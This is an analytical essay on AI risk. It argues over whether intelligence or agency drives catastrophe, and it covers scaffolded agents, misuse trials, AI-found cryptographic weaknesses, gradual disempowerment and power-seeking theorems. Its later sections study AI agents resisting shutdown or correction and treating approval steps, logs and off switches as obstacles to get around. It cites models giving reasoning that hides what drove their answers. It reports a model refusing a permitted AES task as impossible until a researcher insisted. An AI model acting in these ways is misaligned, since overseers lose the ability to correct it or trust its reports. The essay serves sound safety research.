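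The history of agents fits either account. Agents built by running a language model in a loop mostly failed in 2023, but in January 2026 Exponential View wrote that agents "just work". The basic design of the loop has not changed much. Better models made the difference, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from general intelligence and how much from practice at taking actions.

### Why people turn tools into agents

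Premise 3 is that someone will make a capable model into an agent. The best-known argument for it is in Gwern's essay. Gwern compares agents with "tool AIs", which only provide information and leave people to act on it. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools.

One reason to turn intelligent systems into agents is economic. People would rather have a task done for them than get good advice about it. Having a person check each step also slows the work down. If a person accounts for half of the time that each decision takes, making the software infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed. As the software improves, keeping the person means giving up a larger potential gain in speed.

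Human checking may also stop helping as AI systems become more capable. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern says, players increasingly won by exploiting human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

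The other reason is that agents learn better. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a chemical melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it learns from measurements at random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000. If it can choose each temperature, it can test the middle of the remaining range every time, and ten measurements are enough because 2^10 = 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind and the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

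The economic reason is the stronger of the two. Much of what Gwern counts as action happens inside the computation, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, and like the theorem prover's choice of steps, it need not involve any aim in the outside world. AlphaGo learned by acting, but its actions were moves on a board. The economic reason applies directly to systems that act for people. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that developers are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

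Speed doesn't require broad goals. Bayesian Investor suggests that a trading firm could do all of the learning and make the strategic decisions, with people taking part, before it starts the software. The running system could then react to patterns in numbers. It would trade far too fast for anyone to approve each step, so it would have a lot of autonomy, but its goals would be very narrow, covering only the next number it outputs.

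Bayesian Investor is less confident that such limits would survive growth, and uses an imaginary pizza company as an example. The owner can control every policy while the company has a few hundred employees. With thousands, the owner has to delegate, and wants employees who can weigh taste against health without detailed instructions. To expand further, the owner invests in many companies and rewards them for long-term profit, with little control over how they pursue it. Supervision takes more effort at each stage, so people hand over broader goals. Bayesian Investor concludes that human-level services might arrive months to a decade before AI systems with broad goals, which is in effect an estimate of d.

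### Drexler's picture of specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people would have little reason to build a general agent. People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as translating a document, designing an engine or diagnosing a disease. Separate systems can provide these as services, and one of those services can be developing new ones. Together they could in principle do anything that a single general agent could do for its owner. They would also be easier to test, because each has a limited task.

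Translation illustrates Drexler's distinction between knowledge and goals. A translator benefits from knowing psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and a superhuman one might know more about each than any specialist. Its task still ends when it has translated the text. Training it to be faster and more accurate would focus it on translating and give it no reason to plan for next year. On this view, very intelligent systems can spread through the economy without any of them pursuing long-term goals of their own.

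Drexler never claimed that such a world would be safe, and the 2019 report accepts that people could use the same services to build dangerous agents. It describes systems designed to maximise money as a particularly difficult problem. Events since then have moved Drexler further towards premise 3. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that the original report envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler adds that general agents now look easier to build and that "their development seems likely", even though services have made them less valuable.

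Drexler still thinks that most use follows the services picture. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published in January 2026 in Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, argues that "agentic" workflows mostly organise work on particular tasks and don't involve autonomous pursuit of goals. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441* ("My agents are working. Are yours?"), credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first reach people as a collection of services.

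The two descriptions are compatible, since an office agent that spends the night repairing payroll software is providing a service and also acting for hours without approval. Whether premise 3 has come true depends on what it means. If it means that people will connect capable models to tools and let them work unsupervised, it is already true. If it means that people will give a very capable system broad goals with no end date, there is less evidence for it, although ChaosGPT shows that someone was willing to try this with a weak system.

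Drexler's economic argument is about what most buyers want, but premise 3 requires only one person who wants something else. But this person also needs access to a sufficiently intelligent model, which is a difficulty for premise 3. Anyone can build a loop around a model whose weights are public. If a company keeps the weights of its best model secret and monitors how customers use it, a hobbyist may have to wait until a public model matches it. The delay d then depends on how well companies guard their models and how easy scaffolding is to write.

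### Christiano's case for scaffolding

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for premise 4 in 2023. He had founded the group that first tested whether language models could act as dangerous agents, and he was defending the publication of results from such tests, which might help people build better agents. He argued in part that agents made from language models are "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He thought that, at a fixed level of capability, we are safer the more we rely on scaffolding and the less we rely on larger models.

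There were three main reasons:

- *Readable steps.* The scaffold divides a task into steps that people understand, and passes the results along in ordinary language. People can see what the system is doing and have more places to intervene.
- *Weaker components.* If scaffolding makes a system more useful, a weaker model can do the same job. Christiano thought that a model was less likely to deceive its developers the simpler it was.
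- *Less end-to-end optimisation.* End-to-end training applies outcome-based training to a whole chain of steps, and so can reinforce methods that nobody foresaw. In a scaffold such as Auto-GPT, the model proposes each step by guessing what a person would approve of. It would therefore tend to avoid plans that people would find unacceptable.

The notation from earlier makes the claim more precise. Let U(I, A) be how useful a system is, and R(I, A) how risky. Someone who wants more usefulness can raise intelligence or agency. Raising agency is the safer choice if

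(∂R/∂A) / (∂U/∂A) < (∂R/∂I) / (∂U/∂I),

which means that agency adds less risk for each unit of usefulness than intelligence does. The claim is about trading one for the other. It does not imply that adding a scaffold to a given model makes that model safer.

Christiano also worried that if companies spent billions on larger models and neglected scaffolding, a small investment could later make all those models much more powerful at once. Building better agents early would use up some of the easy improvements. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and that a day of preparation was worth about twice as much later, when the systems were powerful. On those numbers, the day lost now and the half day gained later cancel out. *LLMs as a planning overhang* goes further and suggests that it may be better to speed up research on agents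 and slow down tools that plan, so that agents arrive before the planners they could use become too powerful.

### Habryka's reply and how it turned out

Habryka thought Christiano was describing a kind of agent that companies would not build. In 2023, dividing tasks into readable steps hardly improved performance beyond what good prompting already achieved. Another commenter offered Voyager as a counterexample. Voyager used a language model to play Minecraft, and its developers had shown that the parts of its scaffold mattered. Habryka accepted the example, but guessed that a company like OpenAI would build agents with a lot of reinforcement learning and only a little scaffolding. Developers would train models end to end in complicated environments, and the models would learn to do more of their planning internally. Habryka considered this one of the worst ways to develop AI, because the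 results would be hard to check or align.

In reply, Christiano predicted that the gap between a model's immediate answer and its answer after reasoning in writing or using tools would keep growing. He predicted that training on final results would still produce models that reason in steps people can at least superficially follow. He also expected end-to-end optimisation to make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than the effect of training on human ratings.

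Habryka was right about the training, and Christiano's last prediction was wrong. The 18 months of progress that SemiAnalysis describes came from training after pretraining, centred on reinforcement learning, and Cursor's figures also support this. Christiano's first prediction has been more accurate, though for a reason he did not expect. Epoch AI summarises Ord as arguing that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to use longer outputs productively. End-to-end training therefore widened the gap between quick answers and long reasoning.

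AI systems also still reason in words, so people can read many of the steps, as Christiano expected. But readable steps are only useful for safety if they reflect what determines the answer. In experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023, hints in the prompt biased two language models towards wrong answers. The models wrote plausible arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

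Premise 4 may be true of the agents that Christiano had in mind, in which a fairly weak model takes small steps and isn't rewarded for the outcome. People in the same discussion suggested keeping some of this safety by rewarding a model when an overseer judges a step to be good, whatever happens afterwards. But most of the money has gone into agents that combine a strong model, end-to-end training and a scaffold. Premise 4 also holds usefulness fixed, whereas a company that builds a better scaffold will normally put its best model inside it, making the system more useful.

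Drexler's work offers another version of the premise, in which many limited components do the work of one powerful model. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, coordinated small models might outperform large ones on narrow tasks, which could make superintelligence both nearer and safer.

### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on language agents

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini gave a fuller argument that language agents reduce the risk of losing control. A language agent, in their sense, is a language model inside a program that stores the agent's beliefs, goals and plans as sentences. In one experiment, 25 such agents lived in a simulated town. One of them, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the other residents for their votes. A researcher could find out what Sam was trying to do by reading the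 file that stored these sentences.

They argue that this design helps with three problems. The first is that developers often reward the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom, and it turned the block upside down. A language agent can take the instruction in English, and its model wouldn't interpret that as a request to flip the block. The second is that systems learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. A program trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, whereas a language agent can reason that it needs no more keys than there are chests. The third is that people usually can't read a neural network's reasons, while a language agent's plans are in plain language.

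To see how much this might matter, they start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it and on the arrival of human-level AI. They then try out two sizes of reduction:

| Step | Carlsmith | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
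| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This ends in permanent loss of human power | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The size of the result depends almost entirely on the assumed reductions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believe that language agents make the first and third steps "very substantially" less likely, and the table shows the result if that means dividing their probabilities by ten or by two. No experiment supports either number, so the table is better evidence of what they believe than of how safe language agents are.

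They suggest that the safest path to human-level AI may be to increase agency rather than intelligence, by giving agents better memory and more ways to act while avoiding dramatic improvements in the model that does the reasoning. They accept that it might be safer to build no agents at all. But they worry that goals might emerge unexpectedly in very capable oracles, and they think that anyone who invests in agents should invest in this kind.

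Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had argued that the model inside an agent couldn't secretly pursue its own goals, partly because nobody tells it that its outputs control anything. A commenter objected that developers would train language models specifically to serve as agents. Training on long tasks would in effect give the model that information, and it could learn the wrong goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that this would be a different design from the one they were defending, and that they had never claimed every agent would be safe. That is a fair defence of the paper, but companies went on to build the kind of agent the commenter described. Carlsmith's first step is about whichever systems people build, so the reductions in the table depend on a design that has become less typical.

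### What follows if the premises are true

If all four premises hold, intelligence is the bottleneck, because a catastrophe becomes possible soon after models are capable enough, and limiting capability would postpone it more than limiting anything else. Agency can still be necessary for the harm, just as a fire needs oxygen as well as fuel. Fire inspectors look for fuel because oxygen is everywhere, but removing the oxygen would also put out a fire.

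The premises could all be true even if intelligence added no risk without agency, that is, if α were zero in the earlier formula R = αI + βA + γIA. Risk would still correlate closely with intelligence across the systems in use, because people would soon turn each capable model into an agent.

The conclusion also depends on agency staying easy to add, which is partly up to policy. If governments required approval for certain kinds of agent, or companies refused to let their best models run unsupervised, d would grow and intelligence alone would no longer determine the date. A capable model with no agency would be dangerous only if α were positive. To show that it is, someone would have to show that a system that never acts can still make a catastrophe more likely, for example by helping a person who wants to cause one.

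## How capable systems without goals can cause catastrophe

Carlsmith's estimate covers systems that combine advanced capability with planning and an understanding of how power works. One objection is that a person can supply the plan and the strategic judgement while a system does the difficult technical work, and the outcome could be just as bad.

An intelligence agency could have an AI system that is better than any human team at breaking into networks and writing propaganda, but never does anything unasked. The agency's officers would choose the targets, decide when to strike and when to hide, and keep the system secret. If they used it to take permanent control of the world, everyone else would lose power as completely as if the system had taken control for itself. Stuxnet, the sophisticated computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, already worked this way on a much smaller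 scale. It had no goals, and people chose its target and planned the attack.

The objection mostly affects timing. If systems can do the technical work before they can plan reliably over long periods, people with capable tools become dangerous before autonomous systems do. The delay d between building an intelligent model and making it an agent would not protect against those people.

A defender of Carlsmith can reply that the officers and their system together have all the properties on his list, so the example moves agency from the machine to the officers without removing it. That seems right, and it means that misuse cannot show that intelligence would be dangerous in a world with no agents. But it still matters whether the agent is a person or a machine, because police can arrest a person, and conspirators leave messages and payments for investigators to find. One person can also direct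 only so many systems at once, a limit that autonomous systems would not share. However, making a machine passive does not change the goals of the person using it.

The earlier formula R = αI + βA + γIA can describe misuse in two ways. If A is the agency of the machine alone, then a passive system that helps a criminal makes α positive. If A also includes the criminal's agency, the same risk belongs in the joint term γIA. The first definition is more useful for deciding what to do about AI models, because people with bad intentions already exist and a developer cannot change that through a model's design. Under this definition, the size of α is an empirical question.

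### Help for a person who intends harm

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with potentially dangerous laboratory biology. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

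Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI tools, and the other group of 77 could use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed each sample did not know which group had produced it.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. AI users did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% of the others), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, it was larger and significant. Pooling the tasks,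 Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but weak evidence that there was no effect. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI users were also more likely to start the tasks, and a higher proportion of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This could matter for misuse because the expected number of successful attacks is the number of people who try multiplied by each person's chance of success. A system that barely raised each person's chance of success could still increase the risk by getting more people past the first steps.

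Participants' difficulties also show how a user's lack of skill limits the harm an oracle can do. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle a flask of cells better than text can. More accurate models would fix the errors but would not necessarily teach people how to handle cells.

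An expert would recognise more of the wrong answers and know what to ask next, so the results may not apply to a trained biologist with bad intentions. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the results to estimate the worst a frontier model could do, especially one with extra tools. Since every AI user had models from the same period, we cannot tell from the trial how much more a smarter model would help.

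Developers have since released much stronger models. Anthropic has two risk thresholds in this area, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. The thresholds are based on what a model can help people do, so a model could cross either without having goals.

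### Discoveries that are dangerous once known

A system can also produce dangerous knowledge without helping any particular criminal. Suppose an oracle finds a flaw in the mathematics that protects bank transfers. Anyone who learns of the flaw can exploit it, even after the oracle is switched off. The risk is plausible because public-key encryption, which keeps web browsing and messages private, rests on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) calls these assumptions shaky and warns that AI-powered mathematics might break them.

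In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of checking that information is authentic). An international team had designed HAWK to withstand attacks from future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the scheme had survived two years of expert review. The model worked with one researcher for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected amount of computation needed for an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect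 real systems.

The model was working largely as an agent, so this is not a clear case of intelligence creating a hazard by itself. Several copies ran in scaffolding that let them read published research, run calculations and send one another messages. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two eventually agreed that they had an attack. The researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. We therefore can't tell how much of the result came from the model's intelligence and how much from the scaffolding.

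The person's contribution was easier to see in a parallel project, in which another Anthropic researcher asked the model to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, a very widely used cipher. The model at first said this was impossible, and later tried to switch to a different cipher. The researcher replied with a few short messages insisting on the original target, and the model then worked alone for days. It produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though the full cipher remains secure. The model had a lot of autonomy, but some of the persistence came from the researcher.

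The HAWK agents also worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps programs away from outside systems. Their agency was limited in the same way as the theorem prover's. The HAWK result therefore supports the claim that a system can make a hazardous discovery with almost no power to act on the world, but not the broader claim that a system without agency is dangerous. Banning the agents from sending emails or spending money would not have prevented the discovery.

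Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

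It is disputed whether the government tried to stop the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it to make its own progress. The NSA has since disputed such reports and says it isn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

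Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) agrees that researchers should be careful about what they disclose, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If rivals are likely to find the same weaknesses, an early discovery gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI agree, and say they have moved up their own switch to newer encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

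The case for a pause depends on how likely the findings are to leak. Finding a weakness early helps if it speeds up the replacement of vulnerable systems more than it speeds up attackers. It backfires if someone steals the result years before they could have found it themselves and before defenders are ready. Even a quick replacement would not protect everything, because attackers may have already stored encrypted messages to read later. None of this depends on the AI model's goals, so both sides could make the same arguments about a discovery by a human mathematician.

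Still, no catastrophe followed from these discoveries, and broken encryption would not cause a permanent disaster without further steps. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this distinction. A collapse of online banking would be terrible, but people could rebuild, and an argument for extinction or permanent loss of control has to explain why they wouldn't. Knowledge of how to make a new disease is more worrying, because people may have less time to respond and deaths can't be reversed.

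### Losing influence by relying on AI

People might also lose control of their future without any attack or malicious user. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument is roughly this:

1. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes better or cheaper at this work, institutions replace people with it. Those that refuse fall behind competitors that don't.
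3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
4. People then have less money and political influence with which to reverse the change.

A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. If the revenue comes from a few AI companies instead, that reason weakens, and the companies gain influence over the laws that might restrain them. Each decision to replace a worker or an official with AI may look sensible at the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classifies such dangers separately from misuse and misalignment because they come from interactions among many systems and institutions and don't require any one system to behave badly.

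The last step of the argument is the least certain. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions does not by itself permanently disempower people, since they may keep the right to overrule a system and the means to replace it. Voters could also tax AI companies and share the proceeds while they still have the power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to explain why people would not act in time, or why a country that did could not compete with those that didn't. Competition provides a reason, but we don't know whether it would be strong enough.

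If this danger comes from intelligence, it requires little intelligence. Suppose a welfare office uses a simple scoring program to decide claims and dismisses its caseworkers. After ten years, nobody remembers how to assess a claim by hand, so the office cannot abandon the program even if its decisions are poor. Sienicki and Sienicki say that fairly limited systems can be hard to control when they operate at large scale or affect important decisions.

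To disempower a whole society, AI would have to replace people in most of the work that gives them influence, which requires much broader competence than a scoring program has. But it need not be superhuman, since millions of cheap systems with the abilities of an ordinary employee might be enough. Greater intelligence therefore adds to this risk mainly up to the point where replacing people becomes worthwhile. After that, the danger depends more on how much authority people hand over and whether they can take it back.

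Giving a system authority makes it autonomous, and so gives it some agency. The scoring program has no goals, but it decides thousands of cases without human approval. So the danger of relying on such systems is better evidence that a system can be dangerous without goals than that intelligence is dangerous without agency. Companies and governments that adopt these systems in pursuit of profit or security supply much of the goal-directedness.

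Requiring a person to approve every decision would reduce the system's autonomy but might not restore much human influence. An official who has 200 recommendations to sign each day will probably stop reading them. A trusted oracle, which can only answer questions, could have the same effect on a larger scale if ministers and company directors always followed its advice. They would keep the legal power to disagree, but they might no longer understand the issues well enough to use that power.

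## The argument from goal-directed planning and instrumental convergence

The welfare office's scoring program may be hard to replace, but it does nothing to prevent its replacement. If the office starts hiring caseworkers again, the program will not delay their contracts or copy itself to another server. A system that plans towards a goal might do both if it predicted that being replaced would leave the goal unmet. This possibility is the main reason to think that agency adds a danger of its own.

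### Why different goals lead to the same aims

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in 2012. Bostrom's thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims. Suppose an agent wants only to calculate as many digits of π as it can. It will calculate more if it keeps running, keeps that goal, gets better at arithmetic and has more computers. An agent that wants to sell shoes or cure malaria has much the same reasons to survive, keep its goal, improve itself and gather resources.

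Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an extreme example, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) recount in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. An agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might rationally turn the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware.

Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the idea to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. If that is right, a very intelligent system with the goal of calculating π would not adopt a more worthwhile goal through reasoning alone.

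The argument that such a system would resist correction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has a goal that concerns the world, and it chooses actions by predicting their effects on that goal.
2. For nearly any such goal, the system will achieve less if people switch it off, change its goal or take away its resources.
3. The system understands this.
4. So it has a reason to stop people from doing these things.

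People affect the π calculator's goal because they could switch it off and because they use electricity that it could use. The argument therefore doesn't need to assume that the system fears death or hates people. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, makes the same point about dislike of humans. Correction is a problem for the same reason. An engineer who finds that an agent's goal is slightly wrong will want to change it, but the change is a loss according to the agent's current goal.

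However, a reason can be outweighed, and the second premise has exceptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents will then be more willing to deal with it.

### A hazard that adapts to safeguards

Most safety engineering deals with passive hazards. A worn lift cable, for example, is as likely to snap with an inspector present as without one. If a machine has two independent safety devices and each fails in one emergency out of 100, both will fail together in about one emergency out of 10,000. This calculation works because the chance of an emergency doesn't depend on which devices are broken that day.

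Two alarms that each fail one night in a hundred give little protection against a burglar who can find out which nights those are. If the argument above is correct, a capable agent with the wrong goal is like that burglar. It would treat approval steps, activity logs and off switches as obstacles to its goal, and would use its problem-solving skill to get around them.

Testing also becomes less informative, because a safe system and a dangerous one might both pass the same test. The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of the overall argument but accepts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a system which wanted to disempower people would gain little by telling us.

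In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) use terms from risk analysis to separate the hazard in a system itself from exposure, which depends on where people deploy it, and vulnerability, which depends on how well prepared people are. They count agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning as part of the hazard, and call these traits together "Property X". They informally rated AlphaFold as having little or no Property X, ChatGPT as having a low to medium amount, and Gato, a system that performed tasks in many domains, as having a lot. Gato was not a threat to anyone, which fits their view that Property X becomes catastrophic only when combined with great capability.

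### The power-seeking theorem

Critics, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, have suggested that people fear power-seeking machines because they project human drives onto software. Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that machines could tend to seek power without having human drives.

Turner and colleagues model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can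 choose between two states and remain in the better one can expect 2/3.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates its main result with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in an order we don't know. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four. Swapping the values of death and either fruit turns any order that puts death first into one that favours living.

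The theorem extends this to any starting set of rewards. If the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and Tadepalli strengthen this to n times as many when there are n suitable ways to swap the rewards. Shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will, under most arrangements, do better by avoiding it. Turner and colleagues write that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

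### A worked example

A simpler case gives exact numbers. An agent has two buttons. "Shut down" leads to one final state, while "stay on" leads to n final states, and the agent can then go to whichever of them it likes best. Its reward for each final state is a random number, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties don't occur. Each of the n + 1 final states is equally likely to be the best. An agent that plans perfectly presses "shut down" only if shutdown is the best of all, so

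P(stay on) = n / (n + 1).

With n = 2 this gives 2/3, the same as four orders out of six for Pac-Man. With n = 9 it gives 0.9.

Now suppose the agent plans less well. With probability q it works out which button is right for it, and otherwise it presses one at random. Then

P(stay on) = q × n / (n + 1) + (1 − q) / 2.

| Final states behind "stay on" | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
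| 9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.99 |

The pull towards staying on is the amount by which this probability exceeds one half, which is q(n − 1) / (2(n + 1)). It is zero if the agent cannot plan (q = 0) or if staying on opens no more possibilities than shutting down (n = 1). An agent with no goal has no reason to prefer either button, however well it can plan. Better planning matters more when the agent has more options. Raising q from 0 to 1 adds nothing to the pull when n = 1, but adds 0.40 when n = 9. Intelligence therefore also has a role in the argument for agency, because a better planner with the same goal and the same options resists shutdown more reliably.

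The example depends on the confused agent choosing a button at random. Turner and Tadepalli point out that an agent that chose a final state at random would also usually stay alive, in this case nine times out of ten. But that agent would have to know which button leads to its chosen state, which already takes some planning.

The incentive to avoid shutdown also depends on the agent looking beyond the next step. If the agent gives no weight to later rewards, it compares the shutdown state only with the first state it would enter after staying on. With random rewards, either state is equally likely to be better, so the probability that the agent prefers to stay on returns to one half. A short planning horizon can therefore remove the incentive even for an agent that has a goal and reasons well about the next moment.

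Turner and colleagues describe another way knowledge matters. Their agent can go left, to one of two final states, or right, to one of three. To reach either of two states on the right, it must pick the one action that leads there from an astronomical number of useless ones. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random can expect 1/2, one that has learned to reach the three easy states can expect 3/4, and one with full knowledge can expect 5/6. An agent that knows how to reach only the easy states would go left to keep its options open, while one with full knowledge would go right. Turner and colleagues compare reaching the hidden states to winning the lottery, since anyone could choose the right numbers but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win.

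The 2019 theorem covers only optimal agents in a finite, fully observable world. Turner and Tadepalli relax this by requiring only that a system be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. A Pac-Man program that always walks into the ghost, whatever its settings, is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect useful general-purpose systems to be retargetable, because people will want to give them many different tasks. They also caution that a trained system may not pursue the reward used to train it.

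*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls an aim strictly convergent if a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose it than the alternative, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to choose it. In the simple example, staying on is strictly convergent whenever n is more than 1. Even there, it is never absolutely convergent, because shutdown is best with probability 1 / (n + 1).

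### Whether trained systems resemble random ones

Developers do not choose an agent's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but Thorstad thinks it undermines the whole approach. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the two numbers, that person would rather rob her. If we add blackmail and murder as options, then by the formula above three quarters of the possible rearrangements favour a crime. But we wouldn't say that a decent person had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal and avoided it by luck. Upbringing does not assign values to people at random, and Thorstad sees no reason to think that training does so for AI systems.

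Thorstad's other example, Dreamland, challenges the counting of states itself. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If shutting down leads to m final states, the probability of staying on in the worked example becomes n / (n + m). With n = 9 and m = 81, only one agent in ten stays on. Thorstad says that defenders of the theorem must then accept either that most agents would willingly go to sleep, so the danger has an easy fix, or that a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them alike, so the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

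A sensible agent surely would see this, but its reason suggests a better version of the argument. If an agent's goal concerns the outside world, all 81 ways of counting sheep are equally useless to it, whereas the states it could bring about by staying on may differ greatly. The argument only requires that the agent care about things it can influence only while it is running. Most jobs that people would give an agent involve such things. A company wants its payroll to work or its product to sell, and time, money and access help with both. An agent with such a job could therefore find shutdown inconvenient, even if we don't assume its goals are random. However, developers also train agents to accept correction, and we cannot use the theorem to predict which aim will count for more when the two conflict.

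Thorstad also separates three claims:

- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim does not imply the second. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people and the rule of law matter too. Nor does the second claim imply the third, since plenty of people earn money and seek promotion without wanting to rule the world. Having power as the theorem defines it also does not imply taking power from people. An agent that wants to save whales, and is well placed to save them, has a lot of power in Turner and colleagues' sense without having taken any from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather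 resources at others' expense.

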